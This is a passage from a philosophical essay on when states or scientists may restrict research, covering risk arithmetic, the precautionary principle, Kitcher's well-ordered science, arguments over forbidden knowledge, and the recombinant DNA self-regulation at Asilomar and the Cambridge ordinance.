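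The philosopher Stephen Stich (1978) argues in *The Recombinant DNA Debate* that societies cannot avoid this kind of arithmetic, though some people find it repugnant when lives are at stake. Building codes in the American Midwest typically require fewer earthquake precautions than codes in parts of California. Earthquakes do happen in the Midwest, so the main reason must be that the precautions would cost too much. Another merit of the rule is that it makes anyone who warns of catastrophe quantify the risk. Stich describes a "doomsday scenario" argument that a government should ban recombinant DNA research because nobody can prove that the chance of disaster is zero. By that standard, the government would have to ban nearly all science, since the next compound a chemist makes might conceivably be an uncontainable carcinogen.

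Liberals have a different objection, that the rule gives free inquiry no weight of its own. It would require a ban even if the net gain were only one expected life. Carl Cohen's "When May Research Be Stopped?" (1977), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, was an early attempt to do better. As Stich reports him, Cohen would allow a ban only when the balance of harm over benefit passes a certain amount. In symbols, the state may restrict research when *p* × *H* − *B* > *T*, where *T* is the margin added to protect freedom of inquiry. This makes the presumption that defenders of free research want precise, but it commits them to saying how big *T* is, and no one has a convincing method for choosing the number.

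Adding *T* also doesn't help estimate *p*, which nobody knows for many of the worst outcomes. Stich thought that scientists could at least set an upper limit on it. For a recombinant bacterium to cause an epidemic, researchers must create a dangerous strain, and the strain must escape, survive outdoors and compete with wild microbes. Experiments can measure some of these steps. If one experiment in 1,000 led to an escape and one escaped strain in 100 survived, the chance of an epidemic would be at most one in 100,000 per experiment, whatever the odds of the other steps. Such a limit is useful, but it covers only a route that somebody has thought of, and Stich conceded that no data would help much with harms nobody has yet imagined. He also conceded that well-informed scientists give very different estimates, so somebody has to decide whose to use.

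The calculation itself may also be wrong, so a very small probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point in 2010 about safety studies for particle colliders. A study might put the chance of disaster at one in a billion. But if one such study in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the true chance in those cases is one in 1,000, the overall chance is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure.

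A government that wants to suppress something can exploit uncertainty about how likely a harm is. In 1950 the American judge Learned Hand upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders by asking whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the limit on speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that under this formula even a small probability can justify suppression if the imagined harm is grave enough. Revolution was such a grave harm that hardly anybody had to show that its probability was more than a guess. The Supreme Court adopted Hand's test the following year and did not settle on a much stricter one, which requires incitement to imminent lawless action, until 1969.

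Comparing total benefits with total harms also leaves out who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. Stich imagines a vaccination programme that would almost certainly save 100,000 people and kill 1,000 who would otherwise have lived. It would save far more people than it killed, but many people feel uneasy about it. If it would kill 50,000, it would still save more than it killed, but a significant number of people would refuse it because they think the duty not to kill is stronger than the duty to rescue. Research can divide benefits and dangers in a similar way, between patients who may one day get a drug and the cleaners who work in the laboratory building now. The people at risk may also live in other countries or not yet exist, and then they have no vote on the matter.

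Finally, the rule treats an act certain to kill 8,000 people and an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone as equally bad, because both have 8,000 expected deaths. Almost nobody believes this. People who think first of responsibility may find the certain act worse, because whoever does it knows that 8,000 people will die. But humanity would recover from those deaths and could learn from them, whereas the experiment has a small chance of leaving nobody to do so. The danger is clearer when the experiment is repeated. If a hundred laboratories each ran it once a year for fifty years, the chance of extinction would be about one in 200. Most people would regard that as intolerable, though each experimenter had taken only a tiny risk.

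Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), a few years before his article on free inquiry, that a person may gamble with her own life but not with the life of humanity. In his view, Achilles was entitled to choose a short and glorious life for himself, but nobody is entitled to choose one for the species, even to improve the lives of people now living.

### Precaution and Sunstein's objection

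The usual policy for irreversible harms is precaution, which means acting against a threat before scientists have established that it is real. Stronger versions also shift the burden of proof. A much-quoted statement from a 1998 conference at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, placed it on the proponents of an activity rather than the public, which reverses the presumption in favour of research. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one motive for precaution is that governments have often ignored early warnings and suffered for it later.

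Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, though he accepts a good part of it. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, he agrees that regulators need not wait for certainty and that it can make sense to pay to prevent a small chance of complete disaster, as people do when they buy smoke alarms. But he objects that regulation creates risks too. Sunstein (2003) argues that the principle looks workable only to people who consider some of the risks and overlook the others. When they consider all of them, the principle forbids both the research and the ban, so it gives no guidance.

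Research on pathogens, for example, might start an outbreak but may also help to stop one. *Scientific freedom and responsibility in a biosecurity context* (2018), from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, describes this tension. Stich had made a similar point about recombinant DNA, arguing that if the climate changed suddenly, altering crops quickly might be the only way to prevent a famine, and a country that had banned the research would not know how to do it. He compared the doomsday argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends belief in God because the penalty for disbelief might be infinite. The wager fails once we consider that a jealous rival god might damn only Christians.

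Defenders of precaution answer that the two risks may differ in kind, because a later parliament can lift a mistaken ban, with some years of research lost, but nobody can correct a decision to permit research that ends in extinction. Calls to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems rest on the same reasoning. Sunstein himself came to accept a version of it. In "Irreversible and Catastrophic" (2006) he argued that it can be worth accepting some losses now to keep options open, and that catastrophic risks deserve special attention, provided that regulators also count the costs and dangers of the precaution.

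The reply is partly right, but a delay is not reversible for the patients who die during it. Everyone else can still change course, and the defenders' argument depends on that difference. The difference disappears if the restriction might itself lead to catastrophe, as in Stich's famine. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out three conditions under which extreme caution makes sense: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could have outcomes they cannot accept. A ban on a minor cosmetic ingredient that has a remote chance of wrecking an ecosystem might meet these conditions. A ban on research that could prevent the next pandemic meets them less easily, because the gains from the research matter a great deal and doing without them may also be unacceptable.

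Giving the prevention of extinction absolute priority over everything else would also be a mistake. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories giving some reasons infinitely more weight than others go wrong when the weightier reason only probably applies. If any chance of extinction outweighs every ordinary good, people can hardly do anything, since almost any act might contribute to a disaster in some far-fetched way. If chances below a cut-off count for nothing, a person could take many small risks that are each allowed but add up to a large one. Giving extinction a very large but finite weight avoids the worst of these problems, but legislators then have to weigh the risk against the value of the research, and the case for restriction may fail.

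People who count harms more heavily than benefits need to know what would have happened anyway, because that determines whether a ban or permission does the harm. Stich notes that if research would normally go ahead, a ban harms the people the research would have saved. If nobody would normally do the research, those people lose nothing by the ban, and permission harms whoever dies in an accident. Neither starting point is obviously right for a new technology. Advocates of precaution tend to assume the world without the research, and their critics the world with it, which accounts for much of their disagreement.

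### The freedom of future people

Andreas Schmidt, a philosopher at Groningen, thinks liberals should want restrictions on some dangerous activities for the sake of freedom. In *The Freedom of Future People* (2023), he treats a person's freedom as the options open to her. Liberals value options because people differ, change their minds and need to try things out. Schmidt sees no reason why this should stop being true of people born in 2200, so he argues that if today's freedom matters for these reasons, theirs does too. He points to a 2021 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court found against the government's climate legislation because it left too much of the emissions reduction to later years, at the expense of future freedom.

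Schmidt argues that liberals have a strong reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because it would leave nobody any options. He also draws on Maria Paola Ferretti, who holds that imposing a risk on people reduces their freedom even if the harm never happens, since it lowers the chance that they will be able to carry out their plans. Schmidt imagines someone whose partner has resolved to play Russian roulette with him in his sleep at some point during the year. He has lost some freedom before anyone pulls the trigger. On this view, a reckless laboratory reduces its neighbours' freedom every day it operates, and a state that stops it protects their liberty as well as their lives.

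Schmidt cites estimates that begin at 10¹⁴ future people. With that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means 100 million expected lives lost, compared with 8,000 if only the living count, and almost no present liberty could outweigh it. Schmidt calls this the swamping objection. Part of his answer is that concern for future freedom usually favours freedom now. Institutions tend to persist, and he observes that promises of a few years of dictatorship followed by freedom have not turned out well. By the same reasoning, liberals have cause to fear a permanent agency with power over what scientists may study. A long future also strengthens the case for open-ended research, because more people will be able to use the findings.

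Much also depends on why freedom matters. If the state should promote as much freedom as possible, then preventing extinction is hugely important, because it allows many more free people to exist. If the state should instead respect persons, Schmidt accepts that it has no duty of respect to bring free people into existence, so the case for preventing extinction is much weaker on that ground. People alive now still have a claim not to be killed. A restriction on lethal research can rest on that claim alone, which makes it easier to defend to citizens who doubt that trillions of unborn people can have rights.

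### Evidence, milder measures and an end date

This case for restriction lets the state coerce scientists who have hurt nobody, based on an estimate of risk. Anyone who makes it in good faith has to accept conditions on its use, the first of which is evidence. In *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer asked whether free inquiry should itself be exempt from inquiry, a question he called close to heresy for a scientist. Yet he also wrote that anyone who would restrain inquiry "should give full cause." At the least, officials should describe the steps by which the research could cause a disaster, say which of those steps scientists have tested, and publish a range of estimates of the risk. That range may be very wide, as it was when scientists tried to calculate the chance of a laboratory-made influenza pandemic. Officials should also let safety studies continue, because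 stopping them would keep the state from learning more about the risk.

Milder measures come before severe ones, as in the proportionality test. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* quotes Feinberg's formula for penal laws, which contains much the same condition. Irreversible harm changes how this condition works. A regulator can try labels on a household chemical and ban it later if the labels fail, but if a single failure could do irreversible harm, she has to judge in advance whether the milder measure would work. She must still consider containment, and good evidence about it becomes more important.

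There is an extra reason here for the usual requirement of an end date. The restriction rests on an estimate of the probability of harm at a particular time, and that probability may fall as scientists learn to handle the danger. For most research, the simplest arrangement is a law that lapses after a few years unless the legislature renews it, so that its supporters have to make their case again. When the harm would be irreversible, a compulsory review on a fixed date would be safer, because a distracted legislature could let the law lapse while the danger was unchanged.

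## The case for public control over the direction of research

Research that endangers nobody can still be a poor use of public money, and its findings can make some people's lives worse. Defenders of public control think citizens may weigh both concerns when they decide what scientists should work on, because citizens pay for much of the research and live with the results.

Legislatures already shape the direction of research by choosing what to fund. In *Unacceptable Images*, the opening chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, Kitcher compares two requests that American scientists made to Congress at about the same time. Molecular biologists got the money to map the human genome. Physicists wanted roughly ten times as much for the Superconducting Super Collider, a machine for smashing particles together, which Congress cancelled in 1993 because politicians thought other things mattered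 more, even though the machine threatened nobody.

Defenders of the collider called the decision short-sighted because they thought knowledge of the basic constituents of matter was worth having for its own sake. Kitcher doesn't deny its worth, but there are endless truths to discover, and scientists look only for the significant ones. He argues that nobody can rank truths by significance without considering what people care about, whether that is finding a cure or satisfying their curiosity. Physicists can tell Congress what a collider would probably find, but they have no special authority on how much the finding matters compared with what the same money and talent could do elsewhere.

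### Well-ordered science

Kitcher's standard, which he calls well-ordered science, is the research that citizens would choose if they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously. He doesn't want voters to pick projects directly, since most know too little about the options. The philosopher Dale Jamieson set out the steps in *Science's Social Responsibility*, a 2002 review of Kitcher's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

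The imaginary deliberators begin with different preferences. Scientists tell them what each line of research might reveal and how it might be useful. They listen to one another, revise their wishes, and list the problems they want solved, with a weight for each. Impartial experts then estimate the chance that research will solve each problem. A disinterested arbitrator uses the list and the estimates to draw up several possible agendas, and the deliberators vote for the one that best reflects the community's wishes. They also decide what moral limits researchers must observe and how people should apply the results. Science is well-ordered if actual research matches what the deliberators would choose, whatever institutions bring that about.

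Reiss and Kitcher applied the idea to medicine in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (2009). If two diseases are about equally tractable and one causes twice as much suffering, it should get about twice the research money. They cite figures from the early 2000s, when malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis together made up 21 percent of the world's disease burden and received 0.31 percent of its health research funds. By this rule, the four diseases got less than a sixtieth of their share.

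Critics doubt that the standard can guide anyone in harder cases. Rawls's imaginary deliberators choose from a short list of principles of justice, and philosophers still dispute which they would pick. Kitcher's deliberators have to divide a whole research budget and, in his 2011 version, represent everyone alive and people not yet born. Larroulet Philippi (2019) concludes in *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* that nobody can know how they would divide it. A health minister can see that malaria research gets too little money without knowing the ideal budget, but then she hardly needs the deliberators to reach that judgment.

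A more serious problem is that the agreement of ideal deliberators cannot make a policy legitimate. The democratic argument for obeying a law is that real citizens had an equal say in it, and they have no say in an imaginary deliberation. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that the usual reasons for democracy, such as the good effects of taking part, do not apply to an imaginary vote. Well-ordered science is therefore a standard for criticising research budgets, which only an actual legislature can authorise. A minister who overrules parliament because ideal deliberators would have agreed with her has no mandate.

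Keren also points out that people have a right, within limits, to decide how to use their own property, and that a majority shouldn't make those decisions for them. Private funders paid for about 55 percent of the world's health research in 2003, and a majority that steers research through the public budget doesn't interfere with that spending.

### What citizens choose when someone asks them

Kitcher later suggested deliberative polling as a practical substitute for the ideal conversation, as Irzık and Kurtulmus note in *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*. In this method, devised by the American political scientist James Fishkin, organisers poll a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing papers, bring them together to argue in small groups and question experts, and then poll them again. Ordinary opinion polls, including most polls on AI, record only what people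 think before such briefing and discussion.

Organisers have rarely let groups of citizens decide what scientists may study. More often they have asked people what they would like to know. In 2015 the Dutch government invited anyone to submit questions for a national research agenda. It received about 11,700, which panels of scientists merged into 140. The public had plenty of questions, but experts sorted them, so the exercise provides little evidence of how citizens would choose between projects.

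In 2008 a British public research council, about to fund work on nanotechnology for healthcare, held workshops in several cities with a few dozen members of the public. Participants most favoured uses that would give people more control over their own health. They were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat a patient in one step, because these might take decisions away from people. The council considered their views in deciding what to fund. The group was small and the result modest, but the participants gave reasons that scientists and other citizens could debate, and they didn't simply back whatever sounded most impressive. The best-known case of residents judging a research dispute is in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which set up a citizens' board in 1976 to consider recombinant DNA.

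### Findings that harm people already disadvantaged

Kitcher also argues, more controversially, that scientists should not do some kinds of research even if the experiments are harmless. His main examples are studies that look for inborn differences in ability between races or between the sexes.

He imagines a society where one group is worse off, partly because people used to believe its members naturally unfit for certain roles. Most people now disown the belief in public, but traces of it survive. Scientists then start to investigate whether it is true, and Kitcher supposes that five things hold:

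- If people think the evidence supports the old belief, it will revive. If they think the evidence counts against it, the traces will hardly fade.
- A revival will make the group's lives worse, for instance because the government cuts programmes that help them. Nothing comparable will make their lives better.
- People will tend to give the old belief more credit than the evidence warrants.
- The evidence will very probably be indecisive, so that a careful judge would put the chance that the belief is true at about one half.
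- The bias is so strong that most people will read this indecisive evidence as near proof.

The first two make the stakes lopsided, and the others make the lopsided outcome likely. Let *q* be the probability that society takes the old belief as confirmed and *L* the loss to the group if it does. Since the group gains nothing in the other case, its expected change in welfare is

−*q* × *L* + (1 − *q*) × 0 = −*q* × *L*,

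which is negative however small *q* is. Kitcher concludes that scientists ought not to do the research, because nobody should undertake a project that can be expected to make the worst-off worse off still.

Kitcher argues that the same reasoning would not have justified stopping Galileo or Darwin, because they contradicted what nearly everyone believed and so faced audiences biased against them. Someone who announces inborn racial differences today contradicts what people say in public, but many listeners privately want to agree. As evidence, he cites a pattern that has recurred since the nineteenth century, in which scientists announce a new proof of inequality, the public widely accepts it, and painstaking critics show years later that it was unsound.

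The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the research has no benefit for the disadvantaged group. James Flynn, a political scientist, rejected genetic explanations of racial gaps in IQ. While trying to answer Arthur Jensen, the best-known defender of those explanations, he noticed that average scores had been rising for generations. The rise is now commonly cited as evidence that environment has a large effect on scores. If research or the replies to it can help the disadvantaged group, then whether the total is positive or negative depends on how large and how likely that help is, and the argument no longer settles the matter by itself.

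### Kitcher, Victor and Kourany on a ban

Kitcher thinks this research is wrong, but he opposes a law against it. He expects that people who don't understand their own bias would take a ban as proof that officials are hiding an unpleasant truth, and that a ban would let the researchers pose as Galileo's heirs. In his words, "the 'cure' is worse than the 'disease'". If people did understand their bias, he argues, no ban would be needed. He doubts that withdrawing public funds would work any better. He also doesn't expect scientists to hold back voluntarily, because those drawn to the subject are the most likely to think that this time the methods are sound.

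Kitcher calls a ban illegitimate, but his reasons mostly show that it would be unwise, because they concern how people would react. If the backlash could be avoided, perhaps because the public had come to trust the regulator, his argument would give no reason against a ban. Anyone who still thought the ban wrong would need a different argument, about what a majority has the right to suppress.

Victor (2013), in *Scientific Research and Human Rights*, argues that Kitcher's position may not go far enough. She reads him as relying on the scientific community to discourage the research through its own standards. She objects that people who would see a law against the research as a cover-up would see a professional code the same way, and that a code doesn't stop scientists who ignore it. She gives the example of the psychologist J. Philippe Rushton, whose institute received almost $500,000 from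 the Pioneer Fund, a private foundation, for work on racial differences in IQ. In 2005 he and Jensen argued that such differences explained why equal opportunity programmes had failed to close the gaps between groups. Victor thinks explicit restrictions might be better because they at least give the people affected some protection.

Victor looks to American employment law for a model. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer may be liable for a hiring rule that disadvantages a protected group much more than others, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate, unless the business needs the rule. She would hold scientists to a similar duty because they too control access to important goods.

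Her first point is good but proves less than she needs. A professional code would provoke some suspicion, but not necessarily as much as a prosecution, which would put the researcher on the front pages. The employment analogy is weaker. A court can strike down a needless strength test for clerks without anyone losing information. If it penalised a finding because of its effect on a group, it would be penalising a claim about the world. The equivalent of the business necessity defence would presumably be that the claim is true, which the judge can't decide.

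Victor has a stronger case on fairness to researchers. Informal disapproval can be harsh, and researchers get no hearing or appeal. A published rule would at least tell them what is allowed. When the psychologist Cory Clark and her colleagues surveyed 470 American psychology professors in 2021, almost all worried about social sanctions if they said what they believed on taboo subjects, and those with tenure censored themselves as much as those without.

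Janet Kourany, a philosopher at Notre Dame, also wants tighter limits. In *Should Some Knowledge Be Forbidden?* (2016), she notes that scientists have claimed for centuries that women and black people are intellectually inferior, and that they keep doing so even though others have corrected the claims for just as long. She accepts that freedom of research is extremely important, but argues that because everyone already accepts some constraints on it, stricter ones are justified for this research. She and Martin Carrier have also defended the wider idea of virtuous ignorance, which they describe in *Science and the Production of Ignorance* (2020) as ignorance that researchers accept because of their values, as when they respect a person's privacy.

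Silk (2019), in *Forbidden Knowledge in Scientific Research*, explains how Kourany's approach would apply to a scientist comparing domestic violence in black and white communities. The scientist should emphasize the similarities and try to explain the differences by racism or poverty, considering race itself only if those explanations fail. This is much milder than a ban, since it sets the order in which hypotheses are considered without ruling any out. Critics reply that Kourany's article rests its claim of harm on a single experiment, in which women did worse on a mathematics test, and that psychologists have had mixed success in reproducing experiments of that type. A profession could reasonably adopt her rule as a guideline on thin evidence, but a legislature would need much stronger evidence to enforce it.

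### Declining to fund and forbidding

Liberals demand much less justification for refusing a grant than for banning research, because a scientist who is refused a grant can look for money elsewhere. Every grant agency turns down good projects, and scientists who lose a fair competition have no right to complain of censorship. However, a state can use its grants to control more than the work it pays for. In 2013 the US Supreme Court struck down a legal condition that required organisations receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The court held that the government may choose what its money buys but may not use it to dictate what recipients profess as their own belief.

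The difference between refusing to fund research and forbidding it matters less when nobody else will pay for the work. In 2001 the world spent about $102 on diabetes research for every year of healthy life lost to the disease, compared with about $6 for malaria. A diabetes researcher who loses a public grant can try a drug company, but drug companies have little interest in patients too poor to pay. If the state stops funding malaria research, much of it will end.

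A government may turn down a project even when it is the only possible funder. Physicists had no other source of money for a multibillion-dollar collider, but Congress didn't censor particle physics by cancelling it, because the project lost to other uses of the money. It is different for a legislature to exclude a question from funding however good the proposals are. If the state is also the only funder, the exclusion has nearly the same effect as a ban, and the state should have to give reasons that would justify a ban. Where other funders exist, weaker reasons are enough, but the legislature still shouldn't choose topics in order to control what voters learn.

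### What a majority may not do

Public reason limits the public's control over research. A majority may cut funding for geology to pay for hospitals, since people of any faith can see the value of hospitals. The cut would be illegitimate if the majority made it because its members believe that the Earth is 6,000 years old and expect geologists to say otherwise. Citizens who don't share that belief would have no reason to accept the cut, and the majority would be using the state to protect its own opinion from correction.

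A useful test is whether the majority would impose the same restriction if it expected the opposite result. Virus containment rules pass, because an escaped virus is equally dangerous whichever hypothesis it was meant to test. Kourany's guideline would fail as a law, because it treats two explanations of the same facts differently.

Majorities seldom admit to restricting research because they dislike its conclusions. In 1993 researchers funded by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reported that people who kept a gun at home were more likely to be killed there. Three years later, after lobbying by gun owners' groups, Congress barred the agency from using its injury prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control". Congress also cut the agency's budget by $2.6 million, the amount the agency had spent on firearm injury research the year before.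 Supporters had a public reason, that taxpayers shouldn't finance lobbying. But the rule covered advocacy on only one side, and the size of the cut suggests that the research itself was the target. Congress never forbade the research, yet the agency all but stopped funding it for more than twenty years, until the 2020 budget gave the CDC and the National Institutes of Health $25 million for it.

Kitcher's argument is a harder case, because it appeals to the equal standing of citizens, which people of almost any outlook can accept. He would also have scientists leave the question alone, whichever answer they expected. Yet the harm he fears comes entirely from people believing one of the answers, so a majority that merely found that answer offensive could give the same reasons, and might do so sincerely. In 2023 Clark and another group of colleagues reported two studies of 1,865 American adults,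 who read about controversial findings in behavioural science and guessed how other people would react. They consistently overestimated the harmful reactions and underestimated the helpful ones, even when the researchers paid them for accuracy. Those who overestimated the harm more were more inclined to support censorship.

A legislature therefore can't treat its own belief that a finding would be harmful as evidence that it would be. Kitcher thought it would take a lot of detailed sociological work to show that his first two conditions hold in the real disputes over race and sex. Anyone who wanted to turn his moral argument into a law would have to do that work first.

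## Who should decide: recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

Majorities may misjudge their own fears, but scientists may also be poor judges of their own experiments. Biologists learned to make recombinant DNA in the early 1970s. In 1975, in the best-known attempt to let scientists judge such work themselves, a group of biologists met at Asilomar, on the California coast, and drew up safety rules for it. The next year the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, put much the same question to a board of residents. Both groups let most of the research go ahead with precautions, so the two cases differ more in who had the authority to decide than in their results.

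### The 1974 letter

The first objection came from a biologist, Bob Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In 1971 he telephoned Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, about Berg's plan to put DNA from a virus called SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. Pollack was alarmed because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and SV40 could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably. According to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025), Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he talked it over with friends and gave up the experiment a few months later.

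By 1974 several groups were planning similar work. That July, Berg and ten colleagues, including David Baltimore and James Watson, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974) in *Science* on behalf of a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They urged only careful thought before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA. They also called for an international meeting early the next year, and for an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to study the hazards and write guidelines.

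Berg and his colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that the pause would delay or even end some worthwhile experiments. Nobody could enforce the pause. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them observed it.

### Four days at Asilomar

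About 150 people met at Asilomar in February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, and the rest included a few lawyers, physicians, officials, journalists and scientists from companies such as Merck. Nobody came from China or the developing world. Science for the People, a left-wing group of American scientists, was not represented either, and its Boston chapter wrote an open letter arguing that such decisions needed public participation.

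The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. Weapons seemed settled because a treaty banning them took effect a month later, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, but the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret weapons programme that involved members of its delegation at Asilomar. The participants also left aside the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as crops, because they felt unable to assess the risks reliably.

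The scientists at Asilomar also did not discuss money. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. In *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025), Cobb argues that if the news had come out by the time of the conference, the attempt at self-regulation would have looked like a way to get rich quickly.

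The participants had to decide whether to end the pause and on what terms. Watson had signed the letter, but he now thought there was no danger and called out that nobody could even measure the risks. Most of the others accepted rules, partly because they expected the federal government to write harsher ones if they did not.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends that researchers build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. It describes four levels of containment.

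| Level | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that researchers can assess accurately and expect to be slight | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations that should not make an organism much more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
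| Moderate | A real chance of producing something that causes disease or disrupts the environment | Gloves, air pressure lower than outside, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Potentially severe harm to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Scientists could put most frog DNA into bacteria under low containment. DNA from mammals and birds required moderate containment because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. Participants agreed to keep deferring a few kinds of work, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

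The most useful idea at the meeting was to make the bacteria safer. Biologists realised they could breed strains barely able to multiply outside the laboratory, which might reduce the danger by "many orders of magnitude". The organisers admitted that their estimates of risk were intuitive and expected to revise them as evidence came in. They wanted protection to be strictest at the start.

### From promise to rule

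*Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), a post on the blog Making Science Public, compares the 1975 statement to a promise because the scientists bound themselves. The NIH turned that promise into an official rule on 23 June 1976, when it issued guidelines that set physical containment levels from P1 to P4 and separate grades for weakened bacteria. Most members of the committee that drafted the guidelines were biomedical researchers.

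The guidelines applied only to researchers with NIH money, so a company that paid for its own experiments could ignore them. Despite widespread calls for more civilian control, Congress never extended them to private laboratories. In Britain, a government working party on the same techniques had already reported to Parliament in January 1975.

The NIH later relaxed the rules. *Scientific slop*, an October 2026 paper on generative AI in genomics, argues that most of the restrictions were lifted within a decade because of competitive pressure. There was certainly pressure, but the relaxation alone is weak evidence that pressure caused it, since the Asilomar organisers had always meant to loosen the rules if the risks proved smaller than they feared. A better objection is that the NIH both funded the research and decided when it was safe enough to relax the rules.

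### Cambridge takes up the question

Harvard wanted to put a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest kind, inside an existing building in Cambridge. It announced a public meeting in a local newspaper's classified advertisements, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists thought the plan unsafe, and some scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's internal review. In June a weekly paper ran a cover story on "Biohazards at Harvard". Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, describes how a secretary noticed the article and it reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking.

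The council held its first hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI* reports that one protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!" At the second hearing, in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the P3 and P4 containment levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also called for a review board. The council could act because Massachusetts towns have broad powers to protect public health.

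James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the board, and he explained his choice in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of experts, because the experts themselves disagreed and he doubted he could find any without settled views. So he appointed residents, among them a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and an infectious disease physician. The board was slightly less neutral than he had hoped, because one member, the Tufts University scholar Sheldon Krimsky, was close to Science for the People.

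The board met twice a week for four months and ran itself like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for 25 more hours. The research had to be safe "beyond all reasonable doubt". The members concluded unanimously that it could go ahead under rules a little stricter than the NIH's. Krimsky's vote makes this conclusion more convincing, since nobody could accuse him of favouring the laboratories. When the board presented its findings in January 1977, Vellucci wanted to extend the ban by 90 days, but the council agreed to only 30, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*.

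In February all nine councillors, Vellucci included, voted for the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977). Its main difference from the NIH guidelines was that it covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, whoever paid for it. Each institution had to put at least one outside community representative on its safety committee. P3 experiments required specially weakened bacteria, and institutions had to check their workers' guts for escaped organisms, as far as technology allowed. Anyone who broke the rules faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory. The ordinance banned the most hazardous class of work. If the NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level, a city committee still had to approve the change.

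### What scientists did well

People who favour scientific self-government think scientists should set the limits on their own research through professional agreement, with the state at most confirming them. Their position draws partly on Polanyi's account of a scientific community that coordinates itself. Asilomar is their favourite example, and the 1974 letter is their strongest evidence from it. No legislator knew enough in 1974 to see the problem, but Pollack had seen it three years earlier.

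Biologists also acted quickly, though their lead over the public was smaller than it may seem. Seven months passed between the letter and Asilomar, while Cambridge took less than eight months from its first hearing to its ordinance, although it could draw on the NIH's work. The biologists' main advantage was that the pause began as soon as the letter came out, while the debate continued.

They also obtained better compliance than a city could. The people best placed to do the risky experiments, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had signed the letter, and it applied wherever their colleagues worked, whereas Cambridge's ordinance applied only within the city. Some Harvard biologists had to borrow lab space as far away as Cold Spring Harbor, and the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert did crucial cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research centre, because he feared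 the city's rules would delay him. However, the scientists had agreed to a short pause, and nobody knows whether they would have kept to a five-year one. They also knew that Congress might legislate if they failed.

### What scientists had no right to decide

Scientists don't need permission to refrain from an experiment, so the 1974 letter raises no question of legitimacy, even if the signatories were wrong about the danger. The agreement to resume at Asilomar does raise one, because the biologists there had to judge how much risk other people should bear, and a laboratory's cleaners and neighbours had not authorised them to accept that risk.

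Defenders can correctly answer that no law had forbidden the work before 1974, so the biologists were legally returning to a freedom they already had. But they had by then said publicly that the experiments might be dangerous, and officials were about to adopt their view of which precautions were enough. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The NIH guidelines partly fixed this, since the agency had authority over its own grants and Congress could have overruled it. No public body decided anything for private companies until towns began to do so.

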